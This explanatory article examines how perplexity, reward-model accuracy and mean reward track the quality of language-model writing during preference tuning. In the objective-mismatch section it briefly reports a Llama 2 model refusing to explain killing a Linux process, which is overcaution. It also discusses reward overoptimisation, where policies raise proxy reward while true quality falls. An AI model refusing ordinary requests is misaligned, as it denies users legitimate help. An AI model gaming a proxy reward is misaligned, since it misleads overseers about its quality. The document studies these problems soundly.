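# Reward-model accuracy, perplexity and average reward as measures of how well a language model writes

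## How preference tuning works and which numbers are watched

Preference tuning adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Training on a large body of web text makes the model good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference by giving two models an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been through this initial training, gave the right name and then continued with unrelated calendar facts and fragments of webpages. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through preference tuning and other later training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

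Nobody has a formula for what makes the second answer better, so developers collect human judgements and train on those. Judgements are expensive, so from day to day most teams watch three numbers that a computer can calculate without new ones: the model's perplexity on held-out text, the accuracy of a reward model on held-out preference pairs, and the mean reward the model earns during training. Each comes from a different stage of the process.

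### From demonstrations to a tuned model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied an early version of the full process to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests and produced InstructGPT, whose training method became standard.

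It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example responses to prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them token by token. For InstructGPT the examples covered about 13,000 prompts. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the example response, the loss is the average negative log-probability that the model $\pi$ gives to each token in turn:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

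This is the same loss as in the first training on web text, but Lambert explains that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write responses rather than users' questions. The fine-tuned model then becomes the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

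The next step is to collect preference pairs. A labeller reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They did this for about 33,000 prompts.

The pairs serve to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. The link between that number and the labels is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each item in a comparison has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

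$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood means minimising the following loss over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

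The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries had an average score of zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with its labellers' demonstrations.

With the reward model fixed, the policy can be optimised against it. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts at this stage and no human labels at all. The objective has a second term:

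$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy as it stood after fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the current policy generates, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty because it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its responses close to the kind that the reward model was trained on.

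This objective assumes that there is a ground-truth reward that encodes at least some of what people want, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit. Nobody can compute that reward, so training maximises a proxy in the hope that the true reward rises too.

Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model without changing the policy's parameters. The policy writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This also moves the distribution of responses away from the starting point, by an amount that depends only on $n$. The standard formula for that amount is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives about 0.64 nats for $n=4$, 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$, and 10 for $n=60{,}000$. Researchers like the method for experiments because they can optimize harder against the reward model just by raising $n$.

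Training recipes have grown considerably since InstructGPT. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used around a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs. DeepSeek's R1 relied mostly on reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, and several 2026 models train a set of specialists and then distil them into one model. Preference tuning is now one of several components, but it is still the one that deals with tone, clarity and judgement, which no program can check. Some methods tune directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

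### The three numbers on a small example

Suppose a team is tuning a model to answer cooking questions, and one held-out prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" The example response has four tokens: "About", "eight", "minutes" and a full stop. The model gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5.

**Perplexity** is the exponential of the SFT loss, $\exp(L_{\text{SFT}})$. The four probabilities multiply to 0.01, whose negative logarithm is 4.61. Dividing by four tokens gives a loss of 1.15 nats per token, and $e^{1.15}$ is about 3.2. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 3.2 tokens would have the same perplexity. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Since the exponential only rescales the loss, held-out perplexity gives a team the same information as held-out loss.

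**Held-out preference accuracy** is the share of pairs, kept out of training, on which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Take four such pairs:

| Pair | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response | Difference | Correct order? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | no | 0.97 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | yes | 0.08 |
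| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | yes | 0.64 |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so accuracy is 75%. Pairs 3 and 4 count equally towards accuracy, although the reward model separates one by a wide margin and barely separates the other. The average loss, 0.51, reflects this difference in margin; a reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69. Razin and colleagues similarly define accuracy as the probability that proxy and ground-truth reward agree on the sign of the difference between two responses, but they do not specify which distribution the responses come from.

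Reports of reward-model accuracy should state the benchmark's format, because the format determines what guessing would score. Guessing scores 50% when the model chooses between two responses. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

**Mean reward** is the average score that the reward model gives to responses sampled from the current policy, before any KL penalty is subtracted. For a batch of $B$ prompts with one response each, it is $\frac{1}{B}\sum_i r(x_i,y_i)$. Suppose the policy has only two possible answers to the egg question, a clear one that scores 1 and a vague one that scores 0. After fine-tuning, it gives each answer half the time, so the mean reward is 0.5. After some reinforcement learning, it gives the clear answer 90% of the time, which raises the mean reward to 0.9.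 The KL divergence of the new policy from the fine-tuned one is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.037 and the objective is 0.863.

This last calculation didn't involve a person, so mean reward would have risen by the same amount even if labellers would have preferred the vague answer because the clear one gave the wrong time.

### Why teams watch them

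| Number | Stage at which teams log it | Text it is computed on | Direction that looks good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or held-out loss | Supervised fine-tuning, at regular checkpoints | Example responses that people or other models wrote | Down |
| Held-out preference accuracy | Reward-model training, and again when choosing between reward models | Labelled pairs from a fixed dataset | Up |
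| Mean reward | Reinforcement learning, at every step | Responses that the current policy has just written | Up |

All three measures take very little compute once the data and the models exist. Perplexity and accuracy need one pass over a fixed dataset and give the same or nearly the same result each time. Mean reward varies a little with the sampling, but the training loop already computes the scores. A team can therefore plot each measure as a curve, compare settings overnight and stop a bad run early.

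Human comparison is slow and noisy. The training set of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of hours of labelling, plus a good deal of researchers' time to maintain quality. On a sample of summary pairs, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed at almost the same rate. Sampling error adds to the noise. Distinguishing a model that wins 52% of comparisons from one that wins half, at two standard errors, takes about 2,500 independent comparisons, and a training run may have dozens of checkpoints worth testing.

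Researchers use the easily computed numbers to make decisions as well as to track progress. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. They also held a small contest in which two members of the team each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts, and the text with the highest reward-model score won.

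### What counts as quality

What a team wants to know is whether people find the answers better, and there are three usual ways of finding out.

The most direct measure is side-by-side human preference. Labellers choose between two systems' responses to the same prompt, and a system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a given opponent. Stiennon and colleagues compared their models' summaries with those written by the original Reddit posters. People preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-tuned model 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. The InstructGPT team used its own largest fine-tuned model as the common opponent and took test prompts from customers whose data it had not trained on. It also asked labellers to rate each response from 1 to 7.

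Fresh human comparisons are imperfect too. The tuned summarisers wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced their advantage over the reference summaries by about five percentage points. Labellers may also misread what a user wanted, because they didn't write the prompts. Still, these comparisons measure writing quality more directly than any of the three training numbers.

A language model can replace the human labeller at lower cost. The model judge gets the question, both answers and a set of instructions. Lambert reproduces a widely copied set, which tells the judge to assess helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and not to be influenced by the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants. These are roughly the ways in which such judges go wrong. A win rate under a model judge depends on that judge's preferences, and two judges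 can give different verdicts.

The third kind of evidence is task scores, such as the share of mathematics problems solved or factual questions answered correctly. They are objective and repeatable, but they cover only tasks with a checkable answer. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of two large collections of standard language tasks. On customers' prompts, the resulting models won 27% and 30% of comparisons, while InstructGPT won 73% against the same opponent. Only about 18% of the customers' requests were for classification or question answering, and most were for writing text or suggesting ideas.

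### A reward model in place of people

A researcher studying how well mean reward tracks quality would like to measure both at every step of many training runs, but human labellers are too expensive for this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score as the ground truth and called it the gold reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised policies against a proxy and recorded the gold score as well.

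As in real preference tuning, the proxy is trained on a limited number of comparisons, without access to the function that produced them. Because gold scores are almost free, the experimenters could test best-of-$n$ up to $n=60{,}000$. They found that gold reward at first rises with proxy reward, then falls while proxy reward keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) and much other work call this regime overoptimisation.

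The gold model imitates InstructGPT's labellers imperfectly, and its labels contain none of the disagreement found in human labels. It also shares an architecture with the proxy models, so it may be easier for them to imitate than people would be. The general shape of the results is more likely to hold for human judgement than the exact point where the decline begins. Where there is no reward model to optimise, researchers have used other stand-ins for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) treats win rates under GPT-4 as the gold reward.

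### Objective mismatch

Each stage of the pipeline optimizes a different quantity on different data. Fine-tuning raises the probability of example responses. Reward-model training improves how well the model ranks the responses in labelled pairs, and reinforcement learning raises the reward model's score for the responses the policy generates during training. Users' prompts and standards may match none of these. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this problem objective mismatch.

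The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent first learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions and then plans with those predictions. A more accurate predictor doesn't always yield a better plan, since it may be more accurate only in situations that hardly matter to the task. Preference tuning has the same structure, but open-ended writing has no true reward to check against, whereas a robot's designer can usually measure whether the robot did its job.

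Lambert and Calandra examine the connections between the reward model, the policy and the evaluation. They point out that a reward model need not be good just because a policy can easily get a high score from it. Teams nonetheless use computing time to search for stable runs in which reward keeps rising, and that search can favour the wrong reward models. Problems with the data weaken the connection between reward model and evaluation. Reward models in practice reach at most 60–75% agreement with held-out labels, nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement is noise, and the labelled pairs don't match what end users ask. A mismatch is easiest to see between policy and evaluation, because one can plot the policy's reward against its evaluation scores and look for the point where they diverge.

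"The Alignment Ceiling" acknowledges that next-token training also has a mismatch, since its loss concerns single tokens while almost every evaluation judges a whole response. The paper considers the mismatch more treacherous with reward, because engineers habitually read a rising reward curve as direct evidence that the model is improving. Its best-known example of a problem that can go unnoticed is a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because it confused stopping a program with killing a living thing.

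Lambert and Calandra's position paper measures none of these correlations. It claims that the link between reward and later evaluation is assumed without proof, which is weaker than claiming that there is no link. InstructGPT is good evidence that a link often exists, because labellers preferred the fine-tuned model to plain GPT-3 and preferred the model optimised against the reward model to both. Lambert and Calandra also grant that the existing objective works well enough to deserve heavy investment. It is still unclear how far, and under what conditions, an improvement in one number carries over to the next stage. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls one part of this problem the "proxy gap", meaning the gap between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces.

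*DR Tulu* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model for long research questions, with a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge that supplied the reward. A run that skipped the preliminary fine-tuning reached a higher training reward than the run that included it, but did worse on the final evaluations, which used other judges and other instructions. The paper suggests that when all the answers in a batch are poor, the judge may end up choosing between them on irrelevant features. Among runs that began from the same model, reward and final scores usually rose together, so reward was a reasonable way to compare those runs but a bad way to judge whether the fine-tuning had been worth doing.

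## Perplexity and held-out loss as signs of answer quality

"Perplexity" can refer to two different measurements. Held-out perplexity, which teams log during supervised fine-tuning, measures how well the tuned model predicts reference answers it did not train on. Generative perplexity measures how well a different, unchanged model predicts text that the tuned model wrote. In both cases, lower perplexity means better prediction. Neither measurement uses readers' judgments, and they misjudge answer quality in different ways.

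### How held-out loss can mislead

Most prompts have many good answers, and the reference is only one of them. Suppose a model has learned 20 equally good ways to begin its answer to the question about boiling an egg, and gives each the same probability. The reference opening gets 5%, so the loss on the first token alone is about 3 nats. A model that had learned the reference writers' verbal habits would have a lower loss, but its answers might be no better.

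Held-out loss also measures how well a model predicts text it is given, whereas users read text the model generates. The model predicts each token from the reference tokens before it, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. The loss also doesn't depend on the decoding method, which turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, and beam search keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that beam search produced far fewer distinct three-token sequences than human writing contains, however many candidates it kept. In their examples, only methods that draw tokens at random, from either the whole distribution or its most likely part, avoided repetition loops. In a similar test in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022),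 beam search continued a 50-token opening for 200 tokens and repeated whole sentences back to back far more often than people do. The same model, with the same held-out loss, can therefore write readable text or get stuck repeating one sentence, depending on the decoding settings.

Confidence causes another problem. For example, two checkpoints from the same training run could assign different probabilities to a four-token reference answer. The early checkpoint assigns 0.4 to each reference token and 0.5 to a rival token at each position. The later checkpoint assigns 0.9 to three of the reference tokens and 0.001 to the fourth.

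| Checkpoint | Probabilities of the four reference tokens | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Likeliest token matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0 of 4 |
| Later | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 1.81 | 6.1 | 3 of 4 |

The later checkpoint's first choice now matches the reference on three of the four tokens, yet its perplexity has more than doubled. The fourth token accounts for 6.9 nats of its loss, and the other three together account for 0.3. To keep perplexity at 2.5 or below, the checkpoint would have had to give the fourth token a probability of at least 3.5%. Whether its answers are better depends on what that token was. Readers wouldn't notice if the model favored "around" where the reference had "about", but some would notice "eighty" in place of "eight".

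A simplified calculation in Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, shows how general this is. Imagine a model that makes a series of two-way choices, is right a share $a$ of the time, and always gives its chosen option the same probability $c$. Its loss is

$$L = -a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right half the time with confidence $c=0.6$ has a loss of 0.71. To match that, a model with $c=0.9$ must be right 72% of the time, and one with $c=0.99$ must be right 85% of the time. So a model that is right 70% of the time with $c=0.9$ has a higher loss than the model that is right half the time. Underconfidence can also give the more accurate model a higher loss. A model that is right 90% of the time with $c=0.6$ has a loss of 0.55, slightly higher than that of a model that is right only 77% of the time with $c=0.8$.

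In long answers, averaging can hide a mistake almost completely. If a model gives probability 0.99 to every token of a 1,000-token reference except one, and 0.001 to that one, its perplexity is 1.02. The same mistake gave the four-token answer a perplexity of 6.1. Veličković and colleagues prove a stronger result for copying strings of bits. Under assumptions that most current transformers meet, a model that copies some long string correctly and with high confidence must copy a nearly identical string wrongly. Its perplexities on the two strings get arbitrarily close as the strings get longer. They saw the same trend, with more noise, when they asked Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose language model, to copy strings of zeros, some ending in a one.

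How often this matters seems to depend on how familiar the test data are. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to say whether a string of up to 16 bits has an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have worked well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident. Counting bits is very different from writing, but a fine-tuned assistant often gets requests unlike its validation set.

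### Training past the lowest loss

When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 for InstructGPT in 2022, they trained for 16 epochs, or passes over the example responses. The models began to overfit after one epoch, as measured by held-out loss, and training would usually stop there. But the team continued because further epochs improved both the reward-model score and the ratings from human labellers.

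Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. They measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and had ChatGPT grade the model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Both perplexity and the grades rose as training went on. They saw similar trends with 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter models and with other mixtures of training data. Because they had no automatic measure they trusted, they picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts.

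In the LIMA experiment, perplexity and answer quality both rose with the number of training steps. Any two quantities that rise steadily over one run will correlate, so the result doesn't show that higher perplexity makes answers better. ChatGPT graded the answers, and its instructions reserved the top grade for those that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so some of the improvement may have been in layout. The held-out answers all came from Stack Exchange, which supplied only 400 of the 1,000 training examples. Some of the rise in perplexity may reflect the model's move away from that site's style and towards the more uniform assistant style of the answers that the researchers wrote themselves.

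Still, the hand-picked checkpoint did well with crowd workers, who found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, a preference-tuned OpenAI model, on 65%. The workers never compared it with LIMA's own lower-perplexity checkpoints, so the direct evidence that people prefer a model trained past the minimum in held-out loss comes from InstructGPT.

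The four-token example suggests why extra epochs can help. Repeated passes over a small dataset make a model more confident. It follows the format more reliably and sticks to one way of answering, which readers like, but it gives very low probabilities to the many reference tokens that a different writer chose. This explanation is likely but unproven for the two projects, because neither broke its loss down by token.

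### Held-out loss as a forecast

More recent work on mathematics seems at first to contradict this. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) asked which fine-tuned models would do best after further reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Testing this directly is slow, because a single reinforcement learning run took them up to five days. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

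A model's benchmark score after fine-tuning was a mediocre predictor of its score after reinforcement learning. In one setting, with Llama 3 8B, a linear fit between the two explained 43% of the variance in the final scores. Fine-tuning for eight epochs gave better scores than two epochs on the same data, but visibly worse ones after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the shortest worked solutions also raised scores quickly before reinforcement learning, but led to lower final scores than fine-tuning on a random sample.

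Two other numbers did better. One was the loss on held-out worked solutions. The other was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions to a problem is correct. If a model produces $n$ solutions and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Kang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem and calculated pass@64. A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 tries has a pass@1 of under 2% on it but a pass@64 of 69%. For the table below, they varied the number of examples and epochs but used a single dataset for each model. Rank correlation measures how well a metric predicts the models' final order. $R^2$ is the share of variance in half of the models' final scores that the metric explains, using a line fitted to the other half.

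| Model | Measure of success | Benchmark score after fine-tuning (pass@1) | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | $R^2$ | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | $R^2$ | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The $R^2$ values for Mistral are imprecise, with standard errors of around 0.3 for both held-out loss and pass@64, but the ranking results are consistent.

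These findings are compatible with LIMA and InstructGPT because Kang and colleagues asked how good a model would become after more training, while Zhou and colleagues asked how good its answers already were. Kang and colleagues also found, in agreement with the older results, that extra epochs raised the held-out loss and improved the scores after fine-tuning. However, the models with the higher loss then gained less from reinforcement learning.

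This is probably because reinforcement learning raises the probability of good answers that the model already produces now and then, so it can't learn from a problem on which every sampled answer fails. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest would score higher than one that solves every problem 40% of the time. But the second model would have far more room to improve, because it produces a correct solution to every problem within a few tries. Heavy fine-tuning tends to push a model towards the first pattern. A high loss on held-out solutions is one sign of this, since it means the model gives very little probability to valid solutions other than its own.

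The right measure for choosing a checkpoint depends on what happens after fine-tuning. If the model is going straight to users, the minimum of held-out loss is a poor place to stop training. If reinforcement learning follows, a checkpoint with slightly worse answers and a lower loss may be a better starting point. Kang and colleagues tested this only on mathematics and with one reinforcement learning algorithm. The same should apply to tuning against a reward model, because the policy also learns from its own samples there, but their experiments don't cover it.

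Their method has another limit that matters for writing. Held-out loss worked when all the models had trained on samples of the same dataset. The researchers did not use it to compare models trained on different selections of examples, because each selection had its own validation set and the losses were not comparable. Pass@64 still ranked those models well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, but it requires answers that a program can mark.

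### The perplexity of generated text

Generative perplexity avoids some of these difficulties because it needs no reference answer and is computed on the text the model writes. Researchers often use it to check that a change to a model has not damaged its fluency. Its main weakness is that repetitive text gets a low perplexity because it is easy to predict. Suppose a ten-token sentence has an average loss of 3 nats per token under the scoring model, a perplexity of 20. If the text then repeats the sentence nine times, with a loss of 0.05 nats on each repeated token, the average loss over the whole text falls to 0.35 nats and the perplexity to 1.4.

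In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make language models write about a chosen concept, including prompting, fine-tuning and direct changes to the models' internal activations. A separate language model judged how fluent the writing was. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero. One model, whose activations had been steered towards carrots, kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is highly predictable but not fluent. Fine-tuned models wrote elaborate literary sentences that were fluent but had high perplexity.

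A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Two copies of the carrot sentence contain 20 words but only 6 different ones, a ratio of 0.3. The researchers also rated about 1,200 of the outputs themselves, on the judge's scale of 0 to 2, and gave the same fluency score as the judge for about 85% of them. However, repetition was the most common fault in this collection of texts, and a ratio that detects it may be of little use for comparing two competent models. Macocco and colleagues make the same reservation.

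Faults are less obvious in diffusion language models, which begin with a fully masked text and fill in many tokens at once over a set number of steps. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) compares an older model, MDLM, with DiDi-Instruct, a newer one trained to need fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower in all eight comparisons, as measured with two different scoring models. But a language model judge, given the same outputs in groups of eight, scored MDLM higher on quality in seven comparisons and tied the two in the eighth, where DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 4.6 times lower. The researchers read the outputs and found that DiDi-Instruct often repeated whole passages of sensible prose. Each comparison used only 40 outputs per model and no human judges, so the evidence that MDLM writes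 better is modest. There is stronger evidence that a model with much lower perplexity need not produce better writing.

Researchers in this field usually report a second score, the variety of tokens within each output, partly to guard against repetition. Amin and colleagues prove that a second score of this kind can't solve the problem. For any two measures that grade outputs one at a time, a system that only ever produces two different texts can achieve the best possible trade-off between them. Each text's two scores can be plotted as a point, and a system's average scores are a weighted mean of these points, so the best averages lie either on one point or on a line between two. A system could therefore alternate between two fluent documents with a wide vocabulary and score very well on both measures, and the repetition would only show up when outputs were compared with each other.

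In the same experiments, held-out loss also diverged from quality. Lowering MDLM's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.9, which makes likely tokens even likelier, worsened its held-out loss in all 15 combinations of checkpoint and number of steps. With the same temperature and coarser random numbers, which have a similar effect, the judge's quality score rose at every number of steps tested, including from 3.9 to 4.4 out of 10 at 16 steps. The cause is specific to diffusion models, which draw tokens independently when filling them in together. A model can therefore produce "New Angeles" even if it predicts each half of a city's name perfectly. A lower temperature makes such mixtures rarer but the probabilities less accurate. Generative perplexity improved along with quality, falling from 358 to 102 at 16 steps. But when the researchers lowered the temperature of DiDi-Instruct in the same way,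 its perplexity roughly halved and its judged quality did not reliably change.

A model's perplexity on its own output is also a rough measure of how confident it was. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared this measure with human ratings, using a model they had fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale of 1 to 5. On BBC articles, the rank correlation between low perplexity and high ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.256. Leaving ties aside, the lower-perplexity summary was also the better-rated one in about 63% of pairs. On casual dialogues, which were unlike the fine-tuning data, the correlation was 0.068, or about 53% of pairs.

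Perplexity didn't reliably show that the input was unfamiliar either. The model's perplexity was often lower on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles than on the BBC articles it had trained on, and a common failure was summarising a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". Ren and colleagues combined perplexity with a measure of how far the model's internal representation of a text was from those of its training data. This raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.300 to 0.422 across all four sources together.

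### Where loss is still a good guide

Loss works best for comparing similar models on the same familiar data, as in the experiment on counting bits and Kang and colleagues' comparisons within a dataset. In these conditions, it detects small differences better than judged quality does. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted instruction data by four simple properties, such as the length of the response relative to the prompt. They split each ranking into three parts with equal numbers of tokens and fine-tuned a separate model on each part. With two base models and two datasets, that made 48 runs. For most properties, held-out perplexity separated the three parts clearly, with error bars too small to see on the graphs. The scores from a language model judge overlapped heavily.

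Perplexity may have reflected real differences in quality that were too small for the judge to detect, or differences that don't affect quality. The data with relatively long responses are the most encouraging case, with clearly lower perplexity and a tendency towards higher judge scores in all four combinations of model and dataset. But Necula and colleagues ran each setting once, on a tenth of the training data, and looked only at early training. A team that used perplexity to choose data would still need to check the final choice with readers.

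Perplexity can help with choosing data before fine-tuning. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape ...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models and 10 datasets, and measured each base model's perplexity on each dataset. Fine-tuned models tended to improve more on benchmarks when this perplexity was lower, and it predicted the gains better than the similarity in topic between the training data and the benchmark. Because it is measured on the untuned model, it can't help decide when to stop training. The most predictable data is also not always the best choice. Kang and colleagues' short solutions were close to what their models would have written anyway, but the models trained on them gained less from reinforcement learning.

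Held-out loss is least useful once preference tuning has begun, because that stage deliberately shifts probability from some acceptable answers to others. In the earlier example about eggs, reinforcement learning cut the policy's probability of giving the vague answer from 50% to 10%. If the held-out reference had been the vague answer, its total loss would have risen from 0.69 to 2.30 nats because training was working as intended. Some methods that train directly on preference pairs even lower the probability of the preferred answers.

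## What held-out preference accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Held-out preference accuracy measures how often a reward model agrees with people's choices between responses, which is closer than perplexity to what a team wants to know. But an accuracy of 70% may be nearly the best possible on one set of pairs and poor on another, and two reward models with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes.

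### The ceiling set by disagreement

If 70 out of 100 readers prefer the first of two responses, a reward model does best by scoring the first one higher, but that ranking still won't match the choices of the other 30. A perfect model of average taste therefore scores well below 100% against individual labels.

Early reward models already agreed with labellers almost as often as labellers agreed with one another. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. It matched the labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while the labellers matched one another 66.9% of the time. For InstructGPT in 2022, labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The team split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers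 in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group, so a reward model partly learns the tastes of the particular people who labelled its training data.

Recent figures are similar, even when experts do the labelling. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs of long research reports, each labelled by three experts from a pool of 16. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. A model trained on these labels reached 65.7% on held-out pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any such model.

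That bound is probably too low. Agreement between two labellers compares one noisy judgement with another, whereas a model can learn what most labellers prefer. Suppose that in every pair a share $q$ of labellers prefers the more popular response. Two random labellers agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, but a model that always picks the popular response agrees with a random labeller with probability $q$. If the agreement rate is $A$, the ceiling is

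$$q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For $A=71.4\%$, this gives 83%. The ceiling is as low as 71.4% only if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the rest. For real data, the ceiling should fall between these two values. Stiennon and colleagues found evidence of the same effect. The majority choice of three labellers agreed with the researchers' choices 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller.

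Some disagreement comes from carelessness or misreading. The researchers on that project agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, although discussion can also make people conform.

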